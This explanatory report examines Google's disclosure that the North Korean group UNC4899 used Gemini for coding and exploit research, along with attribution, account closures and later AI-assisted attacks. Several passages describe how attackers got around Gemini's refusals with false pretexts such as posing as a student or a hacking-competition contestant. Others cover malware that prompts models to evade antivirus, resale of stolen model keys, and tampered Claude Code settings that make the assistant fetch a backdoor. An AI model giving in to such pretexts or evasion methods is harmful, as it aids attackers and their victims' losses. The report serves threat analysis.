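# The North Korean hacking group UNC4899 and its use of Google's Gemini, 2025

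## Who UNC4899 is and how Google could see it using Gemini

On 5 November 2025, Google reported that UNC4899, a North Korean hacking group, had used Google's Gemini AI models to write code, research exploits and improve its hacking tools. An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw, called a vulnerability, to break in. Google disabled the group's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's team that tracks hackers, described the activity in one short entry of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), its survey of how hackers use AI. People can use Gemini through an app or from their own programs through a programming interface.

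### The group and the state behind it

UNC4899 steals cryptocurrency. US authorities, who call it TraderTraitor, blame it for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and more than $6 billion from Binance in October 2026. In The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea’s TraderTraitor hackers* (2026), an AFP report, Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University said the regime turns such coins into cash through private exchanges or mixing services, which pool many people's coins to hide who owns them, and spends the proceeds on military research and weapons components. A 2024 United Nations report made the same connection more cautiously, qualifying it with "reportedly". This kind of theft appeals to Pyongyang because sanctions cut it off from most ordinary trade and because the thefts need few people and little equipment.

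Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues (2023) described the group's methods in *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023*, written for Mandiant, the incident-response firm that Google owns. They wrote that the group sends tailored messages to people at blockchain companies, above all system administrators and software developers, to get into their employers' networks. This is social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or running malicious software. According to AFP, the hackers usually pose as recruiters offering well-paid jobs.

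Mandiant also knew the group for supply-chain compromise, which means breaking into a supplier or a piece of shared software to reach its customers. Mandiant responded to a set of such attacks in July 2023 and attributed them to UNC4899. Barnhart and colleagues interpret the technique as a way to open many networks with one break-in, so that the operators can then choose the few that interest them. Another North Korean cluster, UNC4736, had also used it in spring 2023, going through the software makers 3CX and Trading Technologies. But when GTIG introduced UNC4899 to its readers in November 2025, supply-chain compromise was the one trait it singled out.

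The group's place inside the North Korean state is harder to establish. AFP reports that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency, has directed much of North Korea's hacking. Mandiant placed an older group, APT38, within the bureau. APT38 stole from banks through the systems they use to transfer money to each other, and Mandiant wrote that UNC4899 "may be" the work of its former members. UNC4899's link to the bureau is therefore inferred from a possible move of staff. In its 2023 organisation chart, Mandiant had stopped assigning groups to individual bureaus because the units moved about too much.

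According to *Beyond Lazarus*, published by the security companies Sekoia and Kudelski Security in September 2026, the bureau is now known as GRIB, and the regime deliberately keeps reorganising the units beneath it. The reshuffling makes agencies compete for Kim Jong-un's favour and stops any of them from building independent power. It also makes it harder for foreign governments to attribute attacks and sanction the right office. Mandiant, the FBI and the security companies agree that UNC4899 works for North Korea, but any more exact attribution deserves caution.

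Newspapers most often attribute North Korean hacking to "Lazarus", but the name does not help much in identifying UNC4899 because sources use it differently. AFP links TraderTraitor to "the broader Lazarus Group", and other writers call it a Lazarus subgroup. Barnhart and colleagues noted that the name most often refers to a different cluster, TEMP.Hermit, which mainly conducts espionage. Sekoia and Kudelski Security have divided the hackers once grouped under Lazarus into six clusters, nearly all of which make money in some way.

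### One group, several names

Each security company collects evidence from its own customers and products, sorts incidents into clusters that share malware, servers or targets, and gives each cluster a label. Two companies with different customers will draw the boundaries differently, and there is no common register to settle where they lie. The evidence on North Korean groups is unusually poor. Mandiant suspected in 2023 that operators from different groups worked in the same place, perhaps even at the same workstations, and obtained servers and domain names together. If so, traces that would normally separate two groups can mislead.

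Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group developed separate systems for naming hacking groups before Google merged the two teams into GTIG. UNC4899 is a Mandiant name, in which UNC stands for "uncategorized". GTIG also lists the alias PUKCHONG, which presumably comes from the Threat Analysis Group's system. The US government calls the group TraderTraitor, and security companies call it Jade Sleet or Slow Pisces.

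In 2023 Mandiant believed that the actor behind the July attacks was "likely" the one others had reported as TraderTraitor. It warned that its own definitions and the public names largely agreed but were unlikely to match exactly. Later writers left out this caution. In December 2024 the FBI and Japan's National Police Agency traced the theft of 4,502.9 bitcoin from the exchange DMM to TraderTraitor, as SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* reported. A summary of the case by the news aggregator Particle.news gives Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces as other names for the same group. SentinelOne's *Don’t Call Us, We’ll Call Your APIs*, published in September 2026, likewise gives UNC4899, PUKCHONG and Jade Sleet as other names for TraderTraitor.

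It seems safe to treat the labels as covering mostly the same people. The caveat still matters for the Gemini case because GTIG, in its November 2025 entry, uses only the names UNC4899 and PUKCHONG and does not mention TraderTraitor or any particular theft. The claim that "the Bybit hackers used Gemini" therefore relies on the labels to connect Google's statement with the FBI's. The connection is probably sound, but Google did not make it in that entry.

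Google has since changed its naming system. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), published on 24 July, it introduced two-word names whose second word marks the origin or type of a group, with NEPTUNE for North Korea. A table that it added on 30 July gives new names to four North Korean groups, and UNC4899 is not among them. Google described the table as a selection and said that it had begun with several dozen of the most active groups. Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Flows & API, and Threat Actor Naming Updates* (2026), release notes from August, repeats that renaming will continue on a rolling basis. A NEPTUNE name for UNC4899 may therefore exist or be on its way, but the July table has none, and SentinelOne was still using the old labels in September. (UNC numbers survive under the new system for clusters in the early stages of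 investigation, an odd description of a group that has carried its number for more than three years.)

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, the new name for UNC1069, is easy to confuse with UNC4899, but Google tracks them as separate groups. Like UNC4899, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE steals cryptocurrency and has used Gemini, and it may also include former members of APT38. In November 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reported Google's account of MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

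### How Google ties an account to a group

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record a user's account details, such as when and from where they sign in, and the text of their conversations. Neither is enough to identify a state hacker. Most of what such hackers ask for looks like ordinary technical work. In November 2025, GTIG described a Chinese group that posed as a contestant in a hacking competition, and pointed out that the same prompts from a real contestant would have been harmless.

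Google has to identify the group largely from evidence outside the conversation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes in general terms how the team follows government-backed hackers and their infrastructure through a wide variety of "technical signals" and matches these with activity on Google's platforms. Analysts go through the prompts, partly with the help of a language model, only after Google has found accounts that belong to a group it already knows.

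In a hypothetical case of such a match, investigators responding to a break-in find a server that the intruders controlled. Weeks later, someone signs in from that server to a Google account with a history of Gemini conversations. Google has not confirmed that it makes this kind of match, but it has the data it would need. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists Mandiant's incident response, Gemini and the group's own research as its sources.

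The conversations can then strengthen the match. GTIG's January 2025 report mentions a North Korean group that asked Gemini about organisations it had earlier tried to attack with phishing and malware, in campaigns that Google had detected. An Iranian group pasted in a script it wanted fixed. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign.

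Google also uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests to a model or the model's answers for misuse. The 2025 reports mention them mainly as something Google improves using what its investigations find. It is unknown whether a classifier was ever the first to flag UNC4899's activity.

In its text on UNC4899, Google did not disclose which signals tied the accounts to the group, how confident it was in that link, how many accounts there were, or whether the group used the Gemini app or the programming interface. Withholding the signals is reasonable, since hackers who learn what gave them away can avoid it next time, but nobody outside Google can check the attribution. It rests on the company's long record in this kind of work and on Mandiant's tracking of the group since at least 2023.

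The method can find only groups that Google tracks, and only the accounts those groups failed to keep separate from their other operations. Stolen access makes identification harder because the account belongs to a victim. GTIG believes that in 2025 Russian hackers' malware used stolen credentials to query a model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Google can see little of how hackers use other companies' models. In January 2025, GTIG could tell that APT43, a North Korean espionage group, had been visiting several publicly available chatbots and image generators, but without the prompts it had to guess why from the group's past behaviour. If a group runs a model on its own machines, no provider has a record of its use. GTIG suggested that Russian hackers, who made strikingly little use of Gemini, might have been running models locally, avoiding platforms under Western control,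 or simply preferring another Western product. UNC4899 had the same options, so what Google saw of its use of AI is best taken as a minimum.

### What Google had found by January 2025

Google's January 2025 report is the baseline for all its later publications on North Korean use of Gemini. It covers the web version of the assistant, and a Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. GTIG found groups from more than twenty countries, including nine from North Korea, more than twenty from China, more than ten from Iran and three from Russia.

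Much of what the nine groups did was research that anyone could do with a search engine. They asked about free web hosting, cryptocurrency, the South Korean and US militaries, and nuclear power plants in South Korea. One group asked about companies across a range of industries and regions. GTIG noted that Gemini returned only public facts about the plants that were easy to find elsewhere.

The groups also asked for help with code. One kept asking for a program that records from a webcam, even after receiving several versions, and GTIG thought it might have been frustrated with the answers. Another got short snippets for detecting whether a program is running on a virtual machine, and asked for help with errors in its encryption code. Malware checks for virtual machines to avoid the isolated systems where analysts study it.

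The third use was for job hunting. GTIG found a North Korean group using Gemini to draft cover letters, ask what particular jobs paid and inquire about vacancies on LinkedIn. These requests wouldn't attract notice if they came from an ordinary job seeker, but GTIG said they were likely connected to a scheme in which North Korea places thousands of IT workers with foreign companies under false identities. The workers send their wages home to the regime.

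GTIG concluded that Gemini was helping government-backed hackers in general work faster and at higher volume, but that they were not yet "developing novel capabilities". When they asked for something openly malicious or more elaborate, Gemini generally refused. GTIG compared the value of tools like Gemini for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two standard toolkits for testing and attacking networks.

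The distinction is useful, but less sharp than it sounds. GTIG wrote in the same report that less skilled hackers could use these models to learn and to build tools more quickly. For someone who could not have written the tool alone, that comes close to a new capability. Google was also judging its own product, from records that only it holds, and its verdict concerned the models of 2024. The section on North Korea does not name UNC4899, so it is not publicly known whether the group was one of the nine.

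## What the group asked Gemini to do

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that UNC4899 used Gemini for coding, researching exploits and improving its tools, and that Google disabled the group's accounts. GTIG wrote that the research into vulnerabilities and exploit development "likely indicates" that the group is building the means to attack edge devices and modern browsers.

### What Google observed and what it inferred

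GTIG observed all three uses but described them in broad categories, and it introduced them with the word "including", which leaves room for others. "Developing code" could mean writing a complete piece of malware or a ten-line script that renames files. "Researching exploits" is even broader, since it covers both asking how a famous old flaw worked and looking for a new one.

GTIG describes the activity as "researching exploits" in the entry's first sentence and as "research into vulnerabilities and exploit development" in the second. The second phrase could mean that the group read about how people develop exploits or that it was developing them with Gemini's help, and the rest of the entry doesn't clarify which GTIG meant.

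GTIG mentions edge devices and browsers only in its inference about the group's purpose. An edge device is equipment at the border of a network that can be reached from the internet, such as a router, a firewall or a VPN gateway. The group presumably asked about flaws in products of this kind, and GTIG inferred the purpose from the questions. That inference is sensible, given that the group's work is breaking into networks. But the questions show only interest, and GTIG named no product or vulnerability that would let an outsider judge how far the work had gone.

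Exploits for edge devices or browsers would be useful to UNC4899, which usually gets in by deceiving people. A flaw in an edge device such as a VPN gateway can open a company's network without any employee making a mistake, and a browser exploit can infect a computer when its user visits a web page. Google Cloud reviewed the zero-days exploited in 2025, which are vulnerabilities that attackers knew of before the maker had a fix. It found that edge devices and security appliances accounted for just over half of the zero-day exploitation it attributed to state espionage groups, and that detected attacks on browsers had fallen to historic lows. An interest in edge devices would therefore be common among state hackers like UNC4899, while an interest in browsers would be less so.

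GTIG mentioned supply-chain compromise only as what UNC4899 is notable for, and did not report that the group used Gemini to plan such an attack. It also did not name a cryptocurrency company as the target of the exploit research. The link to cryptocurrency comes from the introduction to the report's pages on North Korea, where GTIG wrote that the country's hackers use AI in line with their efforts to target cryptocurrency and fund the regime. That is probably true of UNC4899 too, but a general statement about North Korean hackers is weak evidence of what one group wanted from these questions.

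### What Google left out

GTIG did not publish any of the group's prompts or Gemini's answers. It also did not disclose whether Gemini refused any requests, when the activity took place, which version of Gemini the group used, or how many accounts the group had. It did not report any working exploits or victims.

Some of this reticence is normal in reports on hackers, but GTIG gave more detail about other groups in the same report. For APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, it gave the month (August 2025), the programming languages (C++ and Go) and the name of a tool, OSSTUN, that the group was building to control infected machines. It described how TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, used false pretexts to get around refusals, such as posing as a student with a final university project. It also reported that TEMP.Zagros had moved from publicly available tools to its own malware. GTIG also identified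 the Gemini model that PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malware program, contacted to have its own code rewritten.

GTIG does not say whether Gemini refused any of UNC4899's requests, which matters because a refused request would have contributed little to the group's hacking. The report's wording is weak evidence that Gemini answered them. GTIG wrote that UNC1069, the other North Korean group in the report, "attempted to misuse" Gemini to develop code for stealing cryptocurrency, but that UNC4899 "used" it. However, the heading over the UNC4899 entry begins with "Attempting", so the difference may only be stylistic.

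It would also help to know when the group used Gemini, because Google released several models in 2025 and what the group could have got from them depends on which one it used.

### What a model could have contributed

Much of a hacking tool is ordinary software that opens files, sends data over a network and encrypts it. A model can write such parts quickly, translate a program into another programming language and explain error messages. The group still has to decide what the program should do, test it against the defences its victims use and run the servers it connects to. UNC4899 was already carrying out successful attacks in 2023, so the most likely benefit of help with code is saved time.

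To show that Gemini made a real contribution, investigators would need malware from an attack that contains code from Gemini's answers. Google is unusually well placed to make that comparison because it has the conversations and, through Mandiant, samples from victims' networks. The style of the code is weaker evidence. In its February 2026 follow-up, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that AI tools had probably sped up the making of COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages that imitate a cryptocurrency exchange to steal logins. It cited unusually wordy log messages in the code and traces of Lovable, an AI service for building websites. Such clues can indicate that a model wrote something, but not that the people who used it needed its help.

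A model can explain a published flaw, summarise technical advisories and help adapt exploit code that others have released as a demonstration. The group still needs a device or browser to test on, enough expertise to tell a real flaw from a convincing mistake by the model, and a way to deliver the exploit to a victim. Browser attacks are especially demanding because they often require exploiting several flaws in sequence.

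Expertise still mattered with the stronger models of 2026. According to Imperva's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4*, the model found the bugs and helped build a working exploit, but the researcher had to know which paths were worth pursuing. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* likewise reports that the AI needed experienced people to direct it and check its work. By October 2026 the security company XBOW had used a public OpenAI model to build a three-bug attack on Chrome in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). These results don't show what Gemini could do for UNC4899 in 2025, but they make GTIG's inference about browsers more credible as a warning about where the group might go.

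The most persuasive evidence would be an exploit recovered from an attack, aimed at a flaw that the group had earlier discussed with Gemini. By February 2026, GTIG had a similar match for phishing. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The match was looser in a second case, where the Chinese group Temp.HEX gathered information on people in Pakistan and later went after similar targets there. GTIG wrote that in the last quarter of 2025 it had come to better understand how Gemini use carries over into real attacks. Most of that quarter fell after it published the entry on UNC4899.

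Improving existing tools is the use where a model's help is most plausible and hardest to detect from outside. A model can find bugs, adapt a program to another operating system or rewrite it so that antivirus software no longer recognises it, though it may not do these things well. The group has to supply the tool and usually has to show Gemini at least part of the code, which Google then receives. To show that Gemini contributed, investigators would need versions of the tool from before and after the change. They would also need a conversation that explains the difference, because they couldn't tell from the code alone whether Gemini or a programmer had fixed a bug.

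### The trouble with Figure 8

The figure beneath the entry does little to fill these gaps, because nearly all its text is about a different actor in a copy of the PDF edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report stored on 6 November 2025. According to its caption, the figure covers UNC4899's misuse of Gemini across the stages of an attack. Similar figures in the report list specific tasks.

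Figure 6 in that PDF lists fourteen tasks for which a suspected China-linked group used Gemini. Figure 8 repeats eleven of them in the same order and wording, including two stray double spaces, and adds only new headings for the stages of the attack. Someone almost certainly copied the text from one figure to the other, because an analyst describing the two groups separately would not write identical sentences with identical typing errors, even if the groups had asked for similar things.

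The original seems to be Figure 6. The accompanying prose describes the suspected China-linked group working on VMware's vSphere software, Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines), Amazon cloud credentials and macOS, all of which appear in the list. Nothing in GTIG's prose on UNC4899 matches the list. None of the eleven tasks in Figure 8 concerns browsers, edge devices or cryptocurrency, so the figure does not support the one inference GTIG drew about UNC4899.

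The simplest explanation is a layout mistake. A designer may have used the earlier figure as a template and failed to replace all the text, or the old text may have remained in a hidden layer of the PDF that software extracts but readers don't see. The web edition has the figure as a separate image, so a mistake in the PDF may not have affected it. GTIG may instead have found the two groups doing the same things and reused its own descriptions, but this is less likely. GTIG's February 2026 follow-up does not correct the figure or mention UNC4899.

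Until Google clears this up, it would be wrong to attribute any of the eleven tasks to UNC4899. Google disclosed very little about the group, and attributing the tasks to it would give it a detailed record of attacks on cloud systems based on what is probably a copying error.

### Novel capabilities or ordinary productivity

GTIG placed its entry on UNC4899 under the heading "Attempting to Develop Novel Capabilities with AI". This seems to depart from its January 2025 finding that hackers were using Gemini to work faster and had not yet developed anything new. GTIG repeated that finding in the preceding entry, on UNC1069, and described that group's activity as "productivity vs. novel capabilities".

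UNC1069, the group now called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, asked Gemini about cryptocurrency concepts and where wallet applications store their data on users' computers. It had Gemini write bait messages, including excuses in Spanish for missing or rescheduling a meeting. GTIG took these as a sign that AI helps hackers approach victims whose language they do not speak. The group also tried to obtain code for stealing cryptocurrency, as well as fake software-update instructions to trick people into giving up their passwords. It also used faked images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to spread malware, but GTIG did not attribute those to Gemini.

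GTIG did not judge in the entry how novel UNC4899's activity was, and the heading is ambiguous. It could mean that attacks on edge devices and browsers were new for UNC4899, or that the group might have been after something no hacker could do without AI. The entry's second sentence fits the first meaning. But GTIG classed the Gemini use of two other groups as a matter of productivity, even though the suspected China-linked group from Figure 6 was attacking systems it did not know and the Iranian group APT42 was trying to build an AI tool for searching through personal data. By that standard, UNC4899's research would also be a matter of productivity.

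Google gave the UNC4899 case little weight in its other statements of the same day. Google (2025) announced the report as evidence of hackers "experimenting with AI for novel capabilities", but it described the state groups, including North Korea's, as "attempting to misuse AI to enhance their operations". Joyce (2025), a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in the Google newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that hackers were moving beyond productivity gains, citing malware that contacts a model while it runs. Her example of a state group using Gemini throughout an attack was the suspected China-linked one. In February 2026, GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

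Outside critics thought Google had oversold the report, although they were looking mainly at the malware. O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, quoted the security consultant Tony Gee, who called the discoveries "pretty minor". Gee cited Marcus Hutchins's argument that PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini for ways to evade antivirus software, which Gemini cannot provide. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the activity was experimental but still "a step forward from hypothetical". Neither Gee nor Hultquist was talking about UNC4899, but their disagreement is relevant to the word "novel" because PROMPTFLUX shows that an attempt at something new can be far from working, and GTIG had at least published details of it that others could examine.

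A later objection applies more directly to the entries on state groups. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a prompt in which a Chinese group told Gemini to act as an expert in router security and said it was checking a device for flaws. The flyingpenguin blog post *Mark of the Prompt* objected that Google was treating the sender's identity as the evidence, when a legitimate researcher could have sent the same request. Google had already conceded something similar in its November 2025 example of the hacking competition. The objection is not very strong against closing an account, since Google hardly needs to wait for an incriminating question if it has good grounds to believe that a user steals cryptocurrency for North Korea. It is stronger against claims about capability, because knowing who asked a question reveals little about what the answer enabled them to do. In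 UNC4899's case, Google did not even publish the question.

### Whether an exploit has turned up

The clearest support for GTIG's inference would be an attack through a browser or an edge device that investigators traced to UNC4899, but no such attack appears to have become public since November 2025. The most prominent browser case of 2026 appears to involve other groups. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found at least four espionage groups, most of them linked to Chinese state intelligence, attacking Chrome with the same exploit kit from late August. Proofpoint could tell that the groups shared the kit because the code was practically identical, down to the variable names and comments.

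The lack of a comparable finding for UNC4899 counts only slightly against GTIG. Exploits can take a long time to develop, investigators miss some, and hacked companies often keep the details private. The group may also have given up on the idea, or found that deceiving people still worked well enough.

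## Google's account closures and North Korean use of AI since

Google's published response to UNC4899 is a single sentence saying it disabled the group's accounts. Elsewhere in the same November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a longer response procedure in which closing accounts is roughly the middle step.

### From an account to the model

Google first detects the misuse and attributes it to a group, mostly with evidence from outside the conversation. It then disables whatever the group was using, which GTIG's general passages describe as "projects and accounts". A project is the workspace a developer sets up to reach Gemini from a program, so a group that uses the programming interface can lose its project as well as its account. GTIG mentioned only accounts in its UNC4899 entry.

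Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then uses the investigation's findings to strengthen the classifiers and the model. Because a classifier is a separate program, engineers can adjust it to catch a newly discovered pattern of misuse without changing Gemini. They can also train Gemini itself to refuse such requests. These improvements can stop hackers whom Google has never identified, whereas closing an account affects only one group. They may also block security researchers who ask the same questions, and GTIG acknowledged that it has to balance security against usefulness.

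GTIG attached a note about these further steps to its entries on UNC1069, APT42 and several other groups, but not to its entry on UNC4899. The omission probably means little, since APT41's entry also lacks the note and doesn't even mention account closures. Google describes the procedure as routine, so it most likely passed on its findings about UNC4899 too, but it has not confirmed this.

The notes are difficult to evaluate because GTIG published no test results. It repeated nearly the same sentence for one case after another, saying that the model could now refuse to help with such attacks. In one of GTIG's own examples, Gemini declined when a Chinese group asked it to find vulnerabilities on a system the group had already broken into, but gave useful help when the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The group went on using the excuse for other requests. Google reported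 that it later strengthened its protections.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini to write short programs and then runs them. GTIG conceded that the prompts would be unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. If UNC4899's requests for code were similar, a model trained to refuse them would also have to refuse many ordinary programmers' requests.

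### What a closure costs a state group

When Google closes an account, the group using it loses its saved conversations and has to spend time setting up another identity. The group also learns that Google has connected the account to it. If a server or phone number revealed the connection, the group may have to abandon that too, which could set the group back more than losing the account if other operations depend on it. Closing the account also stops Google's analysts from seeing what the group asks next.

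Account closures do the most damage to malware that needs Gemini while it runs. PROMPTFLUX carries a fixed access key and can't have Gemini rewrite its code once Google disables that key. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to operate infected phones, can receive a replacement key from its makers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report.

GTIG has not reported that UNC4899 built Gemini into any malware, and the group keeps whatever answers it received. If Gemini helped the group fix a tool in the summer of 2025, that tool would still work after Google closed the group's accounts.

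The group could also open new accounts. In May 2026 GTIG reported that UNC6201, a group linked to China, had tried to use a publicly available script that automatically registers premium AI accounts, bypasses bot checks and then cancels the subscription. Another China-linked group, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one account need not interrupt its work for long. GTIG did not report either practice from UNC4899, but the tools are public, and the group regularly poses as recruiters, so it should be able to register accounts under fake identities too. GTIG recommends that AI companies look for the network infrastructure behind such pooling services, which could expose many accounts at once.

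Hackers whose accounts are closed can also regain access to AI models with stolen keys. In February 2026, GTIG described a black market for access keys taken from poorly secured AI software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, reports Google's later figures on this practice, which Google calls LLMjacking and in which hackers resell access to a victim's AI models while the victim pays the bill. Some victims lost more than $100,000 a day, and losses reached as much as $1 million before anyone noticed. In one case the intruders sent over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Closing a hijacked account also cuts off the customer who pays for it.

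Google cannot close accounts at other companies or stop hackers from running models on their own machines. In early 2026, however, commercial models still seemed hard to replace. GTIG investigated Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers advertised it as a custom AI running on their own servers, and found that it relied on commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could identify behind the service. GTIG concluded that hackers were struggling to develop their own models and were using established ones instead. This makes closing accounts more worthwhile, at least while commercial models are clearly better than what a group can run itself.

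### North Korean groups after November 2025

In its February 2026 report, GTIG described how the North Korean group UNC2970 used Gemini. The group concentrates on the defence industry and poses as corporate recruiters, much as UNC4899 does with cryptocurrency companies. It used Gemini to gather public information about valuable targets, looking up large defence and cybersecurity companies and asking about particular technical jobs and their salaries. GTIG interpreted this as preparation for posing convincingly as recruiters and as a search for employees through whom the group might gain access. Google disabled the assets involved.

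A real recruiter could have asked all of those questions. GTIG said that such use blurs the line between professional research and preparing an attack, so a classifier seems unlikely to catch it from the text alone. It is hard to tell from the report whether the earlier closures deterred anyone, because it covers the last quarter of 2025 and some of UNC2970's activity may have come before Google announced that it had closed UNC4899's accounts.

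APT45's activity, which GTIG described in May 2026, more closely resembles UNC4899's. GTIG saw APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued vulnerabilities and check whether demonstration exploits worked. It judged that the group was building a larger stock of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes APT45 as a North Korean military group that used AI to test "thousands of exploits". However, GTIG reported thousands of prompts, and a group may need many prompts for one exploit.

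Even so, the finding about APT45 is more serious than the one about UNC4899. GTIG described APT45 repeating a process at scale, whereas for UNC4899 it mentioned only "research" and inferred a purpose. GTIG did not name the model that APT45 used, though Gemini is a reasonable guess because GTIG could see the prompts. It also did not name any exploit the group used in an attack, or any accounts that Google closed in response. The volume of prompts may have helped to expose the group. In its February report, GTIG described a different kind of campaign, in which someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities, and Google's systems recognised it in real time. A group that asks a few questions a day would not stand out in the same way.

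Local AI tools belonging to Kimsuky, which largely overlaps with the espionage group Google calls APT43, were revealed in August 2026. If these tools run entirely on the group's own machines, a provider has no account to close. The case also weakens any argument that fewer appearances in one company's logs mean North Korean groups have moved away from AI.

UNC1069 is the best test of what closing an account achieves, because Google announced in the same November 2025 report that it had disabled the group's Gemini account. A year later the group, by then renamed MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, was still breaking into cryptocurrency companies. In the attacks Cornelißen describes, fake recruiters, whose profile pictures Google recognised as AI-generated, sent people to fake meeting pages, where the victims ran what they thought was a diagnostic script to fix a problem with the call. Once inside a company,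 the hackers changed the settings that its developers share for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. When a colleague next opened the project in Claude Code, the assistant downloaded SOMBERMEME, a backdoor that gives intruders continued access.

Teams are supposed to share these settings, which can legitimately start other programs, so the hackers didn't need to find a flaw in Claude Code. According to Reddy, Google called the attacks an evolution in how North Korea turns generative AI into a weapon. That description could mislead. The profile pictures show that the group used AI-generated material, but Claude Code served as a way to deliver malware, and no model had to write any of it. Neither Google nor Anthropic could have prevented the attack by closing a hacker's account, because the people using the assistant were developers doing their ordinary work. Cornelißen advises reviewing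 changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to code.

The closure in 2025 therefore did not stop UNC1069's attacks. It may have slowed the group, but outsiders cannot tell, and the later attacks did not depend on the service it had lost. The same could easily be true of UNC4899, whose usual methods also start with deceiving an employee.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) does not mention UNC4899 in its reports of February and May 2026. It is unclear whether the group appears in GTIG's two later reports, published on 8 September and 16 November. Neither Cornelißen nor Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, names it in covering the November report. News articles leave out much of a document that takes half an hour to read, so this omission is only weak evidence that the report does not mention the group. Even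 if GTIG did leave the group out, that would not prove it had stopped using Gemini. The suspicions of AI use in the Binance theft of October 2026 do not show that it returned to Gemini.

### AI-built exploits in 2026

In May 2026, some time after it wrote about UNC4899's exploit research, GTIG reported that it had for the first time seen hackers use a zero-day exploit (one for a new flaw) that it believed AI had helped to create. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it to attack large numbers of systems through a popular open-source program for administering computers over the web. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but the attackers still needed a valid password. GTIG worked with the program's maker to get the flaw fixed and thought it might have stopped the attack before it began.

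GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It did not believe the model was Gemini, so it had to judge from the code. The script contained long, textbook-like explanations and a made-up severity score, which a human programmer would have had little reason to add. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code.

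The kind of flaw is better evidence that AI discovered it. The program's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules. Conventional testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, and they tend to miss such contradictions because the code appears to work. GTIG considers advanced models good at spotting them. A skilled human reviewer could also have found the flaw, so AI's role in the discovery is less certain than its role in writing the exploit. GTIG's John Hultquist told Axios that for every zero-day Google could trace to AI there were "probably many more out there". That is plausible, since criminals can easily remove tell-tale comments, but he was estimating cases nobody has seen.

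By September, GTIG had found that criminal and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

In November GTIG described a system it calls "exploit_agent", which it had found on a server that the system's operators had left open to the internet. When a software maker publishes a security fix, the system compares the old and new code, works out which flaw the fix removes, writes an exploit and launches it against sites that have not yet updated. Otto reports that Google considers this the first time hackers have fully automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

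People still had to set the system up. One file had a comment in Russian showing where to enter access keys for AI models, and such comments are the basis for attributing the system to Russian speakers. Google did not name a group or a state. The system combines leading commercial models with models that run locally, so a provider that closed the operators' accounts would disable only part of it. It also left conspicuous traces on the systems it attacked, which criminals targeting many websites can accept more readily than a group preparing one large theft.

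Google has not linked either the criminals' zero-day or exploit_agent to UNC4899, and there is no good reason to attribute them to the group. But they matter for judging GTIG's warning about edge devices and browsers, because a group that only asked questions about vulnerabilities in 2025 could have had much more capable help a year later, with or without access to Gemini.

It is less clear how much attacks in general have changed. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count covers zero-days of every origin, and August could be an outlier. Hundreds of supposed exploits also appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably produced them.

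The security company Recorded Future found that most AI-enabled attacks in early 2026 still augmented existing methods. The finding predates exploit_agent, which is an exception. But the finding fits most of what GTIG reported about North Korea, including UNC2970's research on job titles and the fake recruiters that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE was still using in November.

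## How the group steals cryptocurrency, and where AI could matter

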